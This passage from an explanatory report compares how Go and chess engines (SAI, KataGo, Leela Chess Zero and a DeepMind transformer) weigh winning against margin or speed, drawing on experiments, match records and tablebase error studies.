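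The same arithmetic explains why SAI should win less often at larger settings. Suppose that from this 10-point lead, with β still 1, one line of play ends 2 points ahead and another ends 2 points behind. At λ = 1 and μ = 0.5, SAI values both below 0.001 because both fall far short of the imagined target, so it has almost no reason to prefer the narrow win. At λ = 1 and μ = 0, the range still includes the real komi, and the values are 0.21 for the win and 0.01 for the loss, so SAI still prefers the win.

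SAI sets the range once, at the position where it has to move, and uses it for every future position in that search. If it recalculated the range during the search, it would add an imagined bonus to the losing position after a blunder and overrate the line that led there.

### The price of points

To measure the trade-off, Morandin and colleagues used three strong networks and several weaker ones. They judged the weakest, W3, to be better than a strong amateur but below professional level. They ran 400 games for each pairing and setting, with 1,000 positions searched per move and a komi of 7.5. The results below are averaged over the three strong networks and come from games where the settings took effect only while SAI estimated its chance of winning at more than 50%.

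| λ, μ | White against itself: wins | Average winning margin | White against W3: wins | Average winning margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 69.2% | 8.9 | 97.2% | 7.5 |
| 0.5, 0 | 64.2% | 17.5 | 97.7% | 17.7 |
| 1, 0 | 60.8% | 18.7 | 95.5% | 24.2 |
| 1, 0.5 | 52.5% | 22.4 | 90.7% | 36.2 |

White's advantage in the first row comes mostly from the komi, since the networks estimated a fair komi at 7 points. Against an equal opponent, the strongest setting in the table raised White's average winning margin from 8.9 to 22.4 points, but White won almost 17 fewer games in every 100.

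These margins cover only the games White won, which could distort the comparison. If the setting had only turned the narrowest wins into losses, the average margin of the remaining wins would have risen without any gain in points. This can't be the main cause. At the ordinary setting, White collected about 616 points in its wins per 100 games. Spread over only 52.5 wins, those points would average 11.7, about half of the 22.4 observed. The scores are estimates, because most games ended in resignation and the team used SAI to judge the final position. An expert checked the method on 20 games.

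Against W3, the mildest setting added about 10 points to White's winning margin with no measurable loss of wins, because a much stronger player can take small risks for extra points and still win. A spectator who expected a margin-maximiser to lose more often would not have recognised this one.

Morandin and colleagues report in their longer account that the setting λ = 1 and μ = 0.5 reduced Black's wins against an equal opponent from 30% to less than 1% when SAI used it in all positions. When SAI used it only in positions where it was ahead, Black still won 26.8%. The researchers had expected the unrestricted setting to do some harm, because a player that is behind and assumes a bonus for itself overestimates its position. Black starts these games slightly behind and must take risks to win, but a program that treats the game as level has less reason to take them.

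The same error can help against an opponent who is likely to blunder. The team gave W3 two free stones and gave the strong networks six bonus points to partly compensate. Two of the three strong networks won less than 5% of these games at the ordinary setting, but 12.0% and 22.5% with λ = 0.5. The third network didn't improve, raising λ to 1 didn't help further, and the results with smaller handicaps were inconsistent. Still, the two networks' gains give some support to Kierulf's idea that a program facing defeat would do better to imagine an even game than to make threats its opponent can easily refute.

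### The blind test

In July 2019, the team tested whether human reviewers would see a difference in the moves. For the win-maximiser, they chose a very strong unofficial 9×9 version of Leela Zero, which won all 200 of its games as White against W3. SAI's strongest network, S1, playing White with λ = 1 and μ = 0, had won 194 of 200 games against the same opponent.

The team drew 20 of Leela Zero's wins and 20 of SAI's at random, shuffled them and replaced the names with anonymous labels. Two strong amateurs, ranked 4-dan and 3-dan, independently examined all 40 games. For each game they estimated the final score, said whether they considered the estimate reliable, and noted whether the winner had played any suboptimal moves.

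| | Leela Zero | SAI (λ = 1, μ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Average winning margin, all games | 6.3 | 16.0 |
| Average winning margin, games both assessors found reliable | 6.0 | 15.0 |
| Games with no suboptimal move by the winner | 11 of 20 (55%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |

The two assessors differed by 0.8 points on average in the 32 games where both considered their scores reliable, and by 4.3 points in the other eight. This disagreement is too small to explain the gap of nearly 10 points between the programs. If the two programs had been equally prone to suboptimal moves, a difference as large as 90% against 55% would have been unlikely (p = 0.013).

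SAI was nevertheless the weaker player. In a separate match, Leela Zero won 359 of 400 games (89.8%) against S1 at this setting. A reviewer who took slack moves as a sign of poor play would therefore have wrongly ranked SAI above Leela Zero. The setting probably accounts for part of the match result. In the earlier experiments, using λ = 1 and μ = 0 throughout the game reduced the strong networks' wins against themselves from 69.2% to 57.3% as White and from 30.0% to 11.5% as Black.

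The percentages also show how strongly a single game indicates which program played it. Suppose a game came from one of these two programs, each equally likely, playing White against W3. If the game has no suboptimal moves, the odds that the winner was SAI are only 0.90 / 0.55, or about 1.6 to 1. If it has at least one, the odds that the winner was Leela Zero are 0.45 / 0.10, or 4.5 to 1. A suboptimal move is therefore much stronger evidence than the absence of one, although the second ratio rests on only two SAI games and could easily be off by a factor of two.

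### One network, several styles

The blind test compared programs with different networks as well as different objectives, so an unknown difference in training unrelated to λ could also explain its results. The other SAI experiments make this unlikely. When the strong networks played White against W3 without the restriction, they won by an average of 7.5 points at the ordinary setting and 16.6 at λ = 1 and μ = 0. The assessors' averages for Leela Zero and SAI were 6.3 and 16.0. Changing one number inside SAI thus reproduced almost the whole difference between the two programs.

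S1 also made slack moves when the team left both settings at zero. In May 2019 it won all three games against Hayashi Kozo, a Japanese professional, and the team suspected that it played suboptimally after move 27 of the first game. It won its first game against Oh Chimin, a Korean amateur of about professional strength, by 2.5 points, and its own evaluations suggested slack play from move 20. Two months later the assessors found no suboptimal move in 18 of the 20 games S1 had won with λ = 1.

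These differences in style could not have come from training, because the network was the same. Even a 36-point win over W3 therefore reflects SAI's decision-time objective and not its reward.

Training still made this flexibility possible. In the branched games, the network often had to win under a komi that demanded a large lead on the board, so it practised defending points that an ordinary win-maximiser could have given away. Morandin and colleagues speculate that this practice explains why SAI still plays well when its settings make every position look even. They used λ = 0.1 in some self-play games, but mostly kept both settings at or near zero because higher values seemed to harm performance. Leela Zero learned at a single komi and does not estimate the score, so it has nothing for such a setting to adjust.

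The size of a win is a poor guide even to the decision-time objective unless the observer compares games played with the same colour against the same opponent. The strong networks beat W3 by nearly the same average margin under two different objectives: 17.4 points as Black at the ordinary setting, and 17.7 points as White with λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.

Changing the komi in a fixed position would be a more direct test. Komi adds the same number to every final score, so it cannot change which move has the highest expected score. A margin-maximiser should therefore play the same move at any komi, while a win-maximiser may need to take more risks when the komi is against it. The match with Oh Chimin happened to include such a comparison. SAI played White in the third and fourth games, with a komi of 3.5 and then 1.5, and Oh repeated his moves from the third game up to move 15. At move 16, SAI, with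 both settings at zero, chose a different point in each game. Morandin and colleagues take this to confirm that its evaluation depends on the komi. One pair of moves is weak evidence, since the search is partly random, but anyone with the program could repeat the test on thousands of positions.

The test would work only on a program that takes komi into account. Leela Zero would probably fail it even though it maximises wins, because its network evaluates positions as if komi were 7.5, whatever the real komi is. At λ = μ = 1, SAI would look like a margin-maximiser, because the real komi drops out of its calculation.

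## KataGo: a mixed objective and the 2026 match with Shin Jin-seo

SAI's team could make a trained network play for points by changing a setting. David Wu, who develops the open-source program KataGo, included the score in the objective that KataGo's search maximises, both in training and in matches. In July 2026, KataGo played three games in Seoul against Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, starting each about 18 points behind. Shin won two and remarked that KataGo doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind. Wu has published the objective, so one can calculate how much it should discourage such risks.

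### What a point is worth to KataGo

In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu assigns a utility to every possible final score x, counted from KataGo's side after komi:

u(x) = sign(x) + c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀) / b)

The first term is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second is the score term, in which b is the width of the board, 19 for a full-sized game. The arctangent flattens out in both directions, so the score term always stays between −c and c. Wu set c to 0.5 for the first two days of a 19-day training run and to 0.4 after that. The symbol x₀ is the network's predicted final score from the position where KataGo has to move, and the program resets it at the start of each search.

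Resetting x₀ keeps points valuable in lopsided games. If x₀ were always zero, a player 60 points behind would be on the flat part of the curve, where a point is worth less than a tenth of its usual value. With x₀ at −60, the next point is worth as much as in an even game. The flat ends of the curve stop KataGo from playing for an unlikely win by 100 points. According to KataGo's project page, including the score in the objective leads to strong play when far behind in handicap games and less slack play in won endgames.

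KataGo's network learns to predict the winner and the score separately. The search uses the mixed utility to choose moves, and this also shapes the network, which learns to suggest the moves that the search chose. During training, a new network replaced the old one if it won at least 100 of 200 test games, regardless of the margin.

Predicting the score also helped KataGo learn. Wu trained a version that did not predict the score or the final owner of each point on the board, and estimated that it learned about 1.65 times more slowly. Leela Zero Score, by contrast, became much weaker when the score replaced the winner as its target.

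### A position where KataGo is ahead

Suppose KataGo leads by 2.5 points near the end of a game, and a slack move would cut the lead to 1.5. With c = 0.4, losing that point reduces the score term by 0.4 × (2/π) × arctan(1/19), or 0.0134. The win term averages 2p − 1 when the winning chance is p, so each percentage point of winning chance adds 0.02. One score point is therefore worth about 0.67 percentage points of winning chance.

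If both moves are certain to win, the score term makes KataGo keep the point, while a program like AlphaGo would rate the two moves equally. If the slack move raises the winning chance from 98% to 99%, KataGo gives up the point, because the win term rises by 0.02 and the score term falls by only 0.0134.

The same weighting of wins and points applies to the earlier choice between move A, which wins 99% of the time by 1.5 points on average, and move B, which wins 95% of the time by 12 points. A is ahead by 0.08 on the win term, but B is ahead by about 0.12 on the score term, even after allowing for the wider spread of its results, so KataGo should play B. It would choose A only if c were below roughly 0.25. KataGo gives more weight to points than the mixed player in that example does, and an observer who saw it choose B several times could easily mistake it for a margin-maximiser.

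### A position where KataGo is far behind

Now suppose KataGo is 18 points behind. A quiet move will certainly lose by 18. An attack wins by 2 points if it works and loses by more than 18 if it fails. A win-maximiser should attack however small the chance of success, because the quiet move cannot win. KataGo should attack only if the attack works often enough to make up for the extra points lost when it fails.

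| Result if the attack fails | How often it must work for KataGo to prefer it |
|---|---|
| Loss by 23 | 2.9% |
| Loss by 40 | 9.0% |
| Loss by any larger amount | at most 15.3% |

The last row follows from the limit on the score term. A failed attack can lower KataGo's utility by at most 0.4, so KataGo should accept an attack that works one time in six, even if it loses the whole board the other five times.

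The formula therefore predicts that KataGo will show restraint but still gamble sometimes. Wu, who posts as lightvector, made a similar point in the forum thread *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*. In his example, KataGo passes up a predictable 4-point loss for a complicated move that loses by 20 points on average but has a slim chance of winning. Under the published formula, that chance would have to be about 9% or higher for KataGo to prefer the complicated move.

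### Changes since the paper

In May 2024, KataGo's sample configuration file, *gtp_example.cfg*, still gave the score a total weight of 0.4, now divided between a "static" term (0.10) and a "dynamic" term (0.30). KataGo also moved the centre of the dynamic term 20% of the way towards an even score. A further setting of 0.75 appears to make the curve narrower. If so, the attack that risks a 40-point loss has to work about 7% of the time instead of 9%, so the changes make KataGo only slightly bolder.

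A newer handicap setting matters more for the match. In *KataGo new run*, lightvector explains that he added self-play games in which one side searched more than the other but started at a disadvantage. The network received an extra input indicating which side it was playing. The side with more search learned to complicate the game, while the side with less learned to play solidly. With the setting off, KataGo looks for positions that would be good between equals, but turning it on makes KataGo look for positions that a strong player would win against a weaker one.

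Wu calls this a change of goal, but by this report's definitions it is closer to a change of belief, because KataGo still adds the same two terms and only its assumption about the opponent differs. Either change would make KataGo look bolder to a spectator. The sample file turns the setting on by default in handicap games.

### Three games in Seoul

Shin received a two-stone handicap, so he placed two black stones before White's first move. White's komi was half a point. Broadcasters' programs estimated that Shin started with a 99% chance of winning and a lead of about 18.5 points.

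| Date | Result | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July 2026 | KataGo won by resignation | 245 |
| 19 July 2026 | Shin won by 4.5 points | 290 |
| 21 July 2026 | Shin won by 11.5 points | 221 |

Shin had planned to avoid fighting and protect his lead. Son, who covered the first game, reports that KataGo upset this plan with its second move, approaching Shin's corner stone from three spaces away, which human players rarely do. Shin estimated that the move lost KataGo about a point but said it made a month of preparation useless. He kept his lead until move 103, when he tried to split White's groups and the estimated winning chances shifted in KataGo's favor. He resigned when he was about 29 points behind.

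In the second game, a standard opening sequence of more than 50 moves, which Shin had memorized, settled a quarter of the board. At move 102 he cut through White's large central group, and he was still ahead after the fight. In the third game he concentrated on territory, and according to The Korea Times his estimated winning chance never fell below 95%.

Shin had a five-hour time limit, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds, according to International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*.

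News coverage didn't specify which version of KataGo or which network played. The best account of the settings comes from Lantz (2026), who interviewed the American Go teacher Nate Morse. According to Morse, the organisers had turned off the handicap setting and pondering, which lets KataGo think during its opponent's turn. Morse wasn't one of the organisers, so his account is second-hand.

The third game suggests that they had also changed the resignation setting. Under the sample file's setting, KataGo resigns once its winning chance has stayed below 5% for three turns in a row. If its estimates were similar to the broadcasters', that setting would have made it resign long before move 221.

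### Does KataGo avoid desperate risks?

Shin told reporters after the third game, "Even when it is behind, it doesn't take desperate risks." The score term is one explanation for this caution. A long-shot attack that doubles the chance of winning from 1% to 2% adds 0.02 to the win term, the equivalent of only a point and a half on the board, and most desperate attacks risk losing much more than that.

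Another explanation, which doesn't require a score term in the objective, is KataGo's assumption about its opponent. If the handicap setting was off, KataGo evaluated each attack as if Shin would defend about as well as KataGo itself. It might then have given a trap that would catch a tired human one time in five only a one in a thousand chance of working. Even an agent that cared only about winning would usually prefer another move.

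A near-zero winning chance alone is a poor explanation for sober play, since AlphaGo made futile threats when it was losing its fourth game against Lee Sedol. An agent with a low winning chance plays soberly only if something else determines its choice of move, as the score term does in KataGo.

KataGo may also have trained too little on positions where it was far behind. In the training run that Wu's paper describes, only 5% of games were handicap games, and 90% of those had komi adjusted to offset the extra stones. Once the losing side's chance of winning had stayed below 5% for five turns, the program recorded fewer positions for training. When that chance was 1%, it kept only 28% of them. This explanation is weaker for the 2026 match, because later runs included games between unequal sides.

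Steady pressure is compatible with avoiding desperate risks, because a player that values every point will keep pressing for small gains even when it can hardly expect to win. This could explain some reports that seem to contradict Shin's remark. Korea JoongAng Daily describes KataGo as relentlessly trying to close the gap in the second game, and Shin said that day that its aggressive play had briefly made him think he might lose.

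It is also not always clear which player was being aggressive. Shin started the central fight in the second game. Korea JoongAng Daily attributes the long opening sequence to KataGo, while International Business Times reports that Shin steered the game into it and chose a more complex version than he needed to.

Shin's shrinking lead looks like better evidence that KataGo was playing for points. KataGo gained about 14 points in the second game and 7 in the third while its chance of winning stayed low. *Derived Metrics for the Game of Go* (Egri-Nagy and Törmänen, 2020) describes this as typical of games with a large handicap, in which the lead erodes steadily while the favourite's winning chance stays above 90%. But Morse thinks Shin gave up some of those points on purpose in the third game to simplify the position. The margin therefore reflects Shin's caution as well as KataGo's objective.

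### The strange move in game 1

KataGo's three-space approach is harder to reconcile with the score term. If Shin was right that the move lost a point, KataGo should have played it only if it raised the winning chance by about 0.67 percentage points, a large gain for a player starting at 1%. The handicap setting would explain the move well, since a stronger player who needs to complicate the game has reason to leave familiar patterns. When Morse saw the move, he concluded that the setting was on, and he still considers the move extremely unlikely with the setting off.

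Chance could also have produced the move. The sample file makes KataGo choose somewhat randomly among its candidate moves early in the game, with a "temperature" of 0.5. At that temperature, a move with a tenth as many search visits as the top move is played about 1% as often. So the move may have been an unlikely random choice, or someone may have left the handicap setting on for the first game. Shin's one-point estimate could also be wrong, in which case the move needs no special explanation.

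Whatever its cause, the move had roughly the effect on Shin that a desperate gamble is meant to have. He said he never managed to play the game he wanted afterwards. KataGo may take risks that human players don't recognise as such. In the forum thread about KataGo's score estimates, Morse, posting as TelegraphGo, argued that AI programs complicate games differently from humans because they are more confident about invading. Morse also told Lantz about a game KataGo played against itself, in which the side losing by a point chose the most complicated line available. The line was 50 moves deep, and Morse at first took it for an oversight.

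### A test with the same program

Shin's remark is about equally likely under the score-term explanation and the equal-opponent explanation, so it hardly changes the odds between them. Varying KataGo's settings could distinguish the two explanations. One could take a few hundred positions in which White is 10 to 20 points behind and run the same network on each position four times, once for each combination of score weights (usual values or zero) and handicap setting (on or off).

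If KataGo gambles much more with the score weights at zero, the score term causes its restraint. If it gambles more only with the handicap setting on, the cause is its assumption about the opponent. Even with the score weights at zero, the mixed utility would still influence play, because the network learned its habits while the search was maximising that utility.

Shin's two wins in three games show that KataGo is beatable at two stones under these conditions, but they are weak evidence of how often. If the games are treated as independent trials, the result is compatible with a true winning chance for Shin anywhere from about 9% to 99%. Morse estimates that FineArt, another strong program, wins around 90% of its casual two-stone games against professionals, and the roughly 10% chance this leaves the professional is still within that range. The games are also weak evidence about style in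 general, because Shin changed his strategy after the first one and KataGo faced nobody else.

### Mistakes that no objective explains

Even its author's formula can't show whether KataGo gave up a point deliberately, because that requires knowing what the best move was. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) compared the program with an exact solver on endgame puzzles in which safe stones divide the remaining contested areas. The solver works out the value of each small area separately, then combines them to find the moves that lead to the best possible result.

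The test positions included 22 problems from Berlekamp and Wolfe's book *Mathematical Go*, a modified version of each that the solver could handle, 126 positions from perfectly played games, and 371 positions based on simplified versions of one problem. KataGo 1.12.4 played with a strong network and a much weaker one, with and without search. The table gives the share of moves that the solver counted as correct, averaged over five runs.

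| Positions | Strong network, no search | Strong network, 100 visits | Weak network, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 original problems | 58.2% | 73.6% | 43.6% |
| 22 modified problems | 61.8% | 77.3% | 40.9% |
| 126 from perfect games | 94.3% | 98.3% | 84.0% |
| 371 simplified positions | 99.6% | 99.7% | 97.4% |

In the original and modified problems, White moves first and can win by exactly half a point, so a wrong move turns a win into a loss. This is the strictest form of the close-game check for bad counting. The strong network fails about a quarter of these problems, and those failures are mistakes rather than indifference to the margin. But the puzzles are far harder than most real endgames.

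More search did not reliably remove the mistakes. As Husna and Müller raised the search limit from 100 visits to 102,400, the strong network's success rate rose at first and then fell. In one original problem, after 25,600 visits, KataGo had spent nearly all of them on a losing move and gave every move, including the only winning one, less than a 40% chance of winning. In a modified problem, it found a winning move with a small search but switched to a losing move with a larger one, having rated both winning and losing moves as very likely to win.

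That second case weakens the test suggested for AlphaGo, which treats equal winning chances for two moves as a sign of indifference. KataGo's estimates for the two moves were nearly equal because it had misjudged the position. An observer who saw only those estimates would conclude that the program was indifferent between the moves, even though one of them lost the game. Equal estimates show indifference to points only if both moves win, and confirming that takes an exact solver or a much stronger player.

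### When two moves are equally good

Husna and Müller also asked whether KataGo finds the move with the best *incentive*, a measure from combinatorial game theory of how much a move improves the position. A move whose incentive beats all the others is certain to be optimal. Other moves may lead to the same final result, so a player can miss the best incentive without getting a worse result against perfect play.

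KataGo often kept the best result without finding the move with the best incentive. With the strong network and 100 visits, it found a move that kept the best result in 97.6% of the perfect-game positions that had a single best incentive, but it found the best-incentive move in only 85.0%. In the simplified positions, the figures were 100% and 73.8%. Husna and Müller suggest that KataGo focuses on finding any win instead of learning small differences between moves.

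The figures don't fully support this claim about KataGo's objective. When a half-point win is the best available result, every winning move leads to the same score against perfect play. A margin-maximiser then has no more reason than a win-maximiser to pick the move with the best incentive, unless it expects the opponent to make a mistake later. Husna and Müller acknowledge that their experiments don't fully explain why KataGo misses these moves. They observed that it makes mistakes in long corridors of similar value, where it often prefers a simple capture worth slightly less.

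One of the simplified positions is a better candidate for indifference, but a misreading is the more likely explanation. Neither network solved the position with any amount of search. The side to move was losing anyway, so a win-maximiser would have no reason to look for the best move, but KataGo would, because its score term rewards a smaller loss.

The mistakes sometimes lost KataGo a winning position when it played against the solver. With the strong network and 500 visits, it kept its win in 90.8% of the matches from perfect-game positions and in all of those from the simplified positions.

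### Slack play in ordinary games

Exact solvers can't handle most real games, so observers have to use KataGo's own score estimates as the standard. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen measure a move's effect by how much it changes the estimated final score, and use this to look for people who secretly copy an engine's moves online. In one game, a suspected cheater played almost perfectly until move 86, when his winning chance reached 98%. His moves then became less efficient, but his winning chance did not fall. They interpret this as the "safe play mode" of a program that chooses moves by winning chance, though they had no independent proof that he was cheating.

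The sudden change at 98% favours indifference to points over bad counting as the explanation. KataGo should show less of a change than AlphaGo would, because it still values points when the win is certain. But its sample settings could also cause a change. They cut the search to 40% of its normal length once the winning chance passes 95%, so that human opponents don't have to wait. KataGo may then lose points because it is looking at fewer moves, and those losses are mistakes even though they happen only when it is safely ahead. Anyone using the pattern to infer its objective would first need to give it the same amount of search in every position.

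## Chess programs that delay a won game

A chess game ends in a win, a draw or a loss, with no score margin, so checkmate with a single rook counts as much as checkmate with three queens. The nearest counterpart to a slack move in Go is therefore a move that delays a win without endangering it. Leela Chess Zero, which volunteers adapted from the Go program Leela Zero, became known for such moves. It learns from self-play, and according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero*, training normally adjusts its value output to match the outcome of the game. That target does not include the game's length.

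### A win in 192 moves

Oliver Brausch, who wrote the chess engine OliThink, posted an example in the forum thread *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?* in May 2020. Leela played White against Stockfish 11, and Brausch considered the game won from move 40. By move 123, Black had only a king, while Leela had a knight and a pawn two steps from promotion. Leela took 12 more moves to promote the pawn, and promoted it to a rook instead of a queen. Eight moves later, it left the knight where Black's king could capture it. A king and rook can force mate against a lone king in at most 16 moves, but Leela took 49.

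Under the 50-move rule, a player can claim a draw once each side has made 50 moves, or 100 half-moves in total, without a capture or a pawn move. Leela delivered checkmate on the 97th half-move. Its evaluation, measured roughly in pawns, had fallen from +92 at the promotion to +7 at move 183, then jumped to +128 at move 186, when mate was six moves away.

Brausch wrote that Leela (LC0) sacrificed pieces for nothing in any winning endgame and played well only when the game was close to a draw under the 50-move rule. He found this funny because "it appears like LC0 is torturing the losing side". Other users called the habit trolling.

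### Cruelty, bad play or indifference

A cruel program, in this sense, would prefer long games to short ones. Brausch's game is good evidence that Leela had no such preference. Every pawn move restarts the fifty-move count, so a program that preferred long games should delay each pawn move until the count is nearly full. Leela made 13 pawn moves between moves 55 and 135, and never went more than 18 moves without a pawn move or capture. If it had waited nearly 50 moves before each pawn move, that part of the game could have lasted more than 600 moves instead of 80.

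Bad play doesn't explain the delay well either. A program that couldn't mate with a rook would have kept moving aimlessly until the game was drawn, but Leela finished the game once further delay would have led to a draw.

The program's indifference to how quickly it wins explains both the wandering and the sudden improvement. While the count is low, almost every sensible move keeps the win, so the moves have nearly equal values and small errors in the estimates can determine which one the program plays. The rook is enough to win, so the knight adds little to the program's chance of winning. Near the limit, only moves that make progress still win, so a program that maximises its chance of winning has to play them.

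The knight sacrifice may have helped slightly. Leela's evaluation rose from +41 to +70 after Black captured the knight, perhaps because the capture restarted the fifty-move count. If so, Leela gave up a piece to gain time it would not have needed if it had given mate.

Calling this torture implies that the program has a preference about its opponent's experience, or at least about the length of the game, but the moves are consistent with a program that has neither preference. A human who played this way would know how to finish the game and would probably be prolonging it on purpose, which may be why the description seemed natural.

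### Predicting the moves that remain

To fix this, the developers added an output to the network that predicts how much longer the game will last. Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) announced this "moves left head" six days before Brausch's game, which he played with the older version 0.24.1. The developers hoped that the search would use the prediction to win in fewer moves, and that the network would learn to do the same from self-play games with less shuffling.

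Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters* describes how the prediction affects the choice of move. Leela values positions on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. When the value Q of a position is above 0.80, the search adds a bonus to moves that should shorten the game:

bonus = min(slope × half-moves saved, maximum) × (1.65 × Q − 0.65 × Q²)

The last factor equals 1 when the win is certain. Leela Chess Zero used a slope of 0.0088 and a maximum of 0.1 in the season 21 final of TCEC, a computer chess championship. With those settings, when the win is certain, a move expected to finish the game ten half-moves sooner earns a bonus of 0.088, and the bonus stops growing at a little over 11 half-moves.

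If Leela can win or draw an ending but cannot lose it, and a draw counts as 0, the value of a position is the chance of winning. A bonus of 0.088 for finishing quickly can then outweigh a drop of almost 9 percentage points in that chance. The current default maximum bonus is 0.03, or 3 percentage points, so a current copy should take much smaller risks to finish quickly.

Like KataGo's score term, the bonus adds a limited reward for something that doesn't affect who wins. In *KataGo*, a discussion among Leela's users, Smith (2021) called slack play the Go equivalent of Leela's trolling and suggested extra credit for faster mates or winning with more material. Another participant objected that extra material is a poorer guide to winning in chess than extra territory is in Go. He thought a reward for shorter wins might help, but would be of little use if it reduced the chance of winning.

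When Leela is losing badly, the setting does the opposite and adds a bonus to moves that should lengthen the game. An observer who inferred a preference for delay from a lost game would therefore be right, although the same inference from Brausch's won game was wrong.

A program could have the new output without using it. Leela Chess Zero's *Releases* explains that in version 0.26.0, from mid-2020, the default threshold was 1.0, so the bonus never took effect unless the user changed that setting. Leela Chess Zero later lowered the threshold to 0 and then raised it to 0.8, which is still the value in the parameter list. Anyone judging Leela's objective from a game would need to know the version and settings as well as the network.

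The evidence that the repair works is mainly users' impressions. In the forum thread *Lc0 Game Length*, Brian Richardson wrote that the output did not seem to make Leela stronger but tended to reduce the trolling. A participant in Smith's discussion said that the project lacked the measurements and experiments to tell whether it had helped. A current version with default settings should hurry once it is clearly winning, but this is a prediction from its settings that tests would have to confirm.

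### What the tablebases measure

Chess offers an unusually good check for bad play because databases called tablebases give the correct result of every position with only a few pieces left. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller compared Leela 0.27 with tablebases covering all non-trivial endings with three or four pieces, including the kings. They tested a strong network and one from very early in training, without search and with 400 simulations per move. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss.

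The table adds up their counts for the six four-piece endings, which contain about 20.6 million positions.

| Share of positions with a mistake | Early network | Strong network |
|---|---|---|
| Without search | 10.0% | 0.23% |
| With 400 simulations | 0.83% | 0.0035% |

The strong network made no mistakes in any of the 24,692 positions with a king and rook against a king, even without search. This ending took Leela 49 moves against Stockfish. That game used a different version of Leela and probably a different network, but the strong network's result makes it hard to believe that the ending was too difficult for Leela.

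More search also fixed the mistakes that Haque and colleagues examined one by one. In one position with a pawn against a rook, Leela preferred a drawing move until it had run about 12,000 simulations. But KataGo sometimes switched from a winning move to a losing one when it searched more.

These error rates don't measure delay, because a Leela that always chose the slowest win would have an error rate of zero. Haque and colleagues left for future work the questions of how often the program keeps a win but moves further from mate, and how often it would run into the 50-move rule.

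In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller extended the comparison to 1% of five-piece positions. Without search, Leela 0.29 made mistakes in 1.32% of winning positions and Stockfish 15.1 in 1.47%. In drawing positions, the rates were 1.07% for Leela and 1.67% for Stockfish.

Leela did worst relative to Stockfish in some of the most one-sided endings. With a queen and rook against a pawn, Leela's network spoiled 1.14% of the wins, compared with 0.26% for Stockfish's. With rook against rook, Leela's spoiled 0.23% and Stockfish's 1.63%. Perhaps a network that learns only from results gets little practice in finishing efficiently when it is far ahead. But other differences between the programs could explain the pattern. Haque's strong network also made no mistakes with a queen against a lone king, an ending in which the later study found 173.

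A researcher could use the same tablebases to test for indifference directly. Some of them list the number of moves to mate, which would show how much longer Leela takes than necessary. Sadmine and colleagues set the 50-move count to zero throughout, but the researcher could repeat each position with a higher count. If Leela took longer than necessary at zero but played the fastest win at 90 half-moves, indifference would be the better explanation. Taking longer than necessary at both counts would indicate bad play.

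### Is tree search to blame?

In June 2020, a poster called carldaman offered another explanation in Brausch's thread. A version of the chess program Komodo with tree search also "trolls" in endings. He recalled that Komodo's developers blamed the combination of tree search and tablebases, and he wondered whether Leela's neural network was being wrongly blamed. This is a second-hand account of the developers' view, but the mechanism is plausible.

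When a tablebase only identifies which moves win, all of those moves are equally certain to win. Leela's default settings let it choose any of them. An option that restricts it to the moves that lead most quickly to a capture or pawn move is off by default. This could explain why *Leela endgame training?* describes Leela playing "in a completely aimless manner" in a won queen ending, even though it had access to tablebases.

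Whether a tree search favors shorter wins depends on whether the values it compares include the length of the game. The moves-left bonus works inside the same search and makes it favor the shorter win. Stockfish searches differently, but it also distinguishes wins by length, since it reports a forced mate by the number of moves needed.

If Komodo's version had the same habit without Leela's training, wandering is direct evidence of the values a program uses to choose moves and only indirect evidence of how it learned them. Leela Chess Zero's *Recent Releases of lc0* lists modes in version 0.32.0 that use only the network's value or policy output, alongside the usual search, so comparing play with and without search would be fairly easy. If the same network wandered without tree search, the search could not be the whole explanation.

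### A chess player without search

A program from Google DeepMind shows that a chess program can delay a won game without using tree search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to play chess without looking ahead. They used Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in positions from 10 million online games. The network learned to predict those estimates, and the program played the move with the highest prediction. Its largest version reached an Elo rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess.

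Stockfish reports a forced mate as a number of moves instead of the usual score. Ruoss and colleagues converted every such report into a 100% chance of winning, so a mate in 3 and a mate in 5 had the same label. They also sorted the percentages into 128 equal bins. By their conversion formula, the top bin starts at an advantage of about 13 pawns, so many winning positions where Stockfish had found no forced mate shared a label with mate in one.

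In a game against a human, one of the smaller transformers could have mated in 3 with a knight check but played a different one that led to mate in 5. A single two-move delay is harmless if the program follows the new mating line, but this program had no record of its earlier moves and could switch lines from one move to the next. Ruoss and colleagues report that it sometimes failed to take a virtually guaranteed win, risking a draw or even a loss.

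Every extra move is another opportunity for a mistake. If the chance of spoiling a win is e on each move, the chance of spoiling it at some point in n extra moves is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

The transformer's own error rate in won positions is unknown, so the table borrows rates from the tablebase studies of Leela.

| Chance of a mistake per move | 5 extra moves | 50 extra moves | 150 extra moves |
|---|---|---|---|
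| 0.0035% (strong network, 400 simulations) | 0.02% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 0.23% (strong network, no search) | 1.1% | 10.9% | 29.2% |
| 1.32% (later study, no search, winning positions) | 6.4% | 48.5% | 86.4% |

The calculation gives only a sense of scale, because it treats mistakes as independent and assumes that game positions are as difficult as the average tablebase position. Leela with search can delay a win for 150 moves at little risk. This agrees with Dietrich Kappe's comment in *Does someone have any ideas how to improve the endgame play?* (2020) that Leela's endings had good results but poor aesthetics. A program without search that delayed its wins in the same way could easily end up with draws and losses.

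Delaying won games may have lowered the transformer's results against other programs. Its rating against bots was only 2299, and Ruoss and colleagues suggest this is partly because humans tend to resign hopeless positions while bots play on. They also suggest that human and bot ratings may not be comparable, or that bots punish the transformer's tactical mistakes more severely. They did not test which explanation is right.

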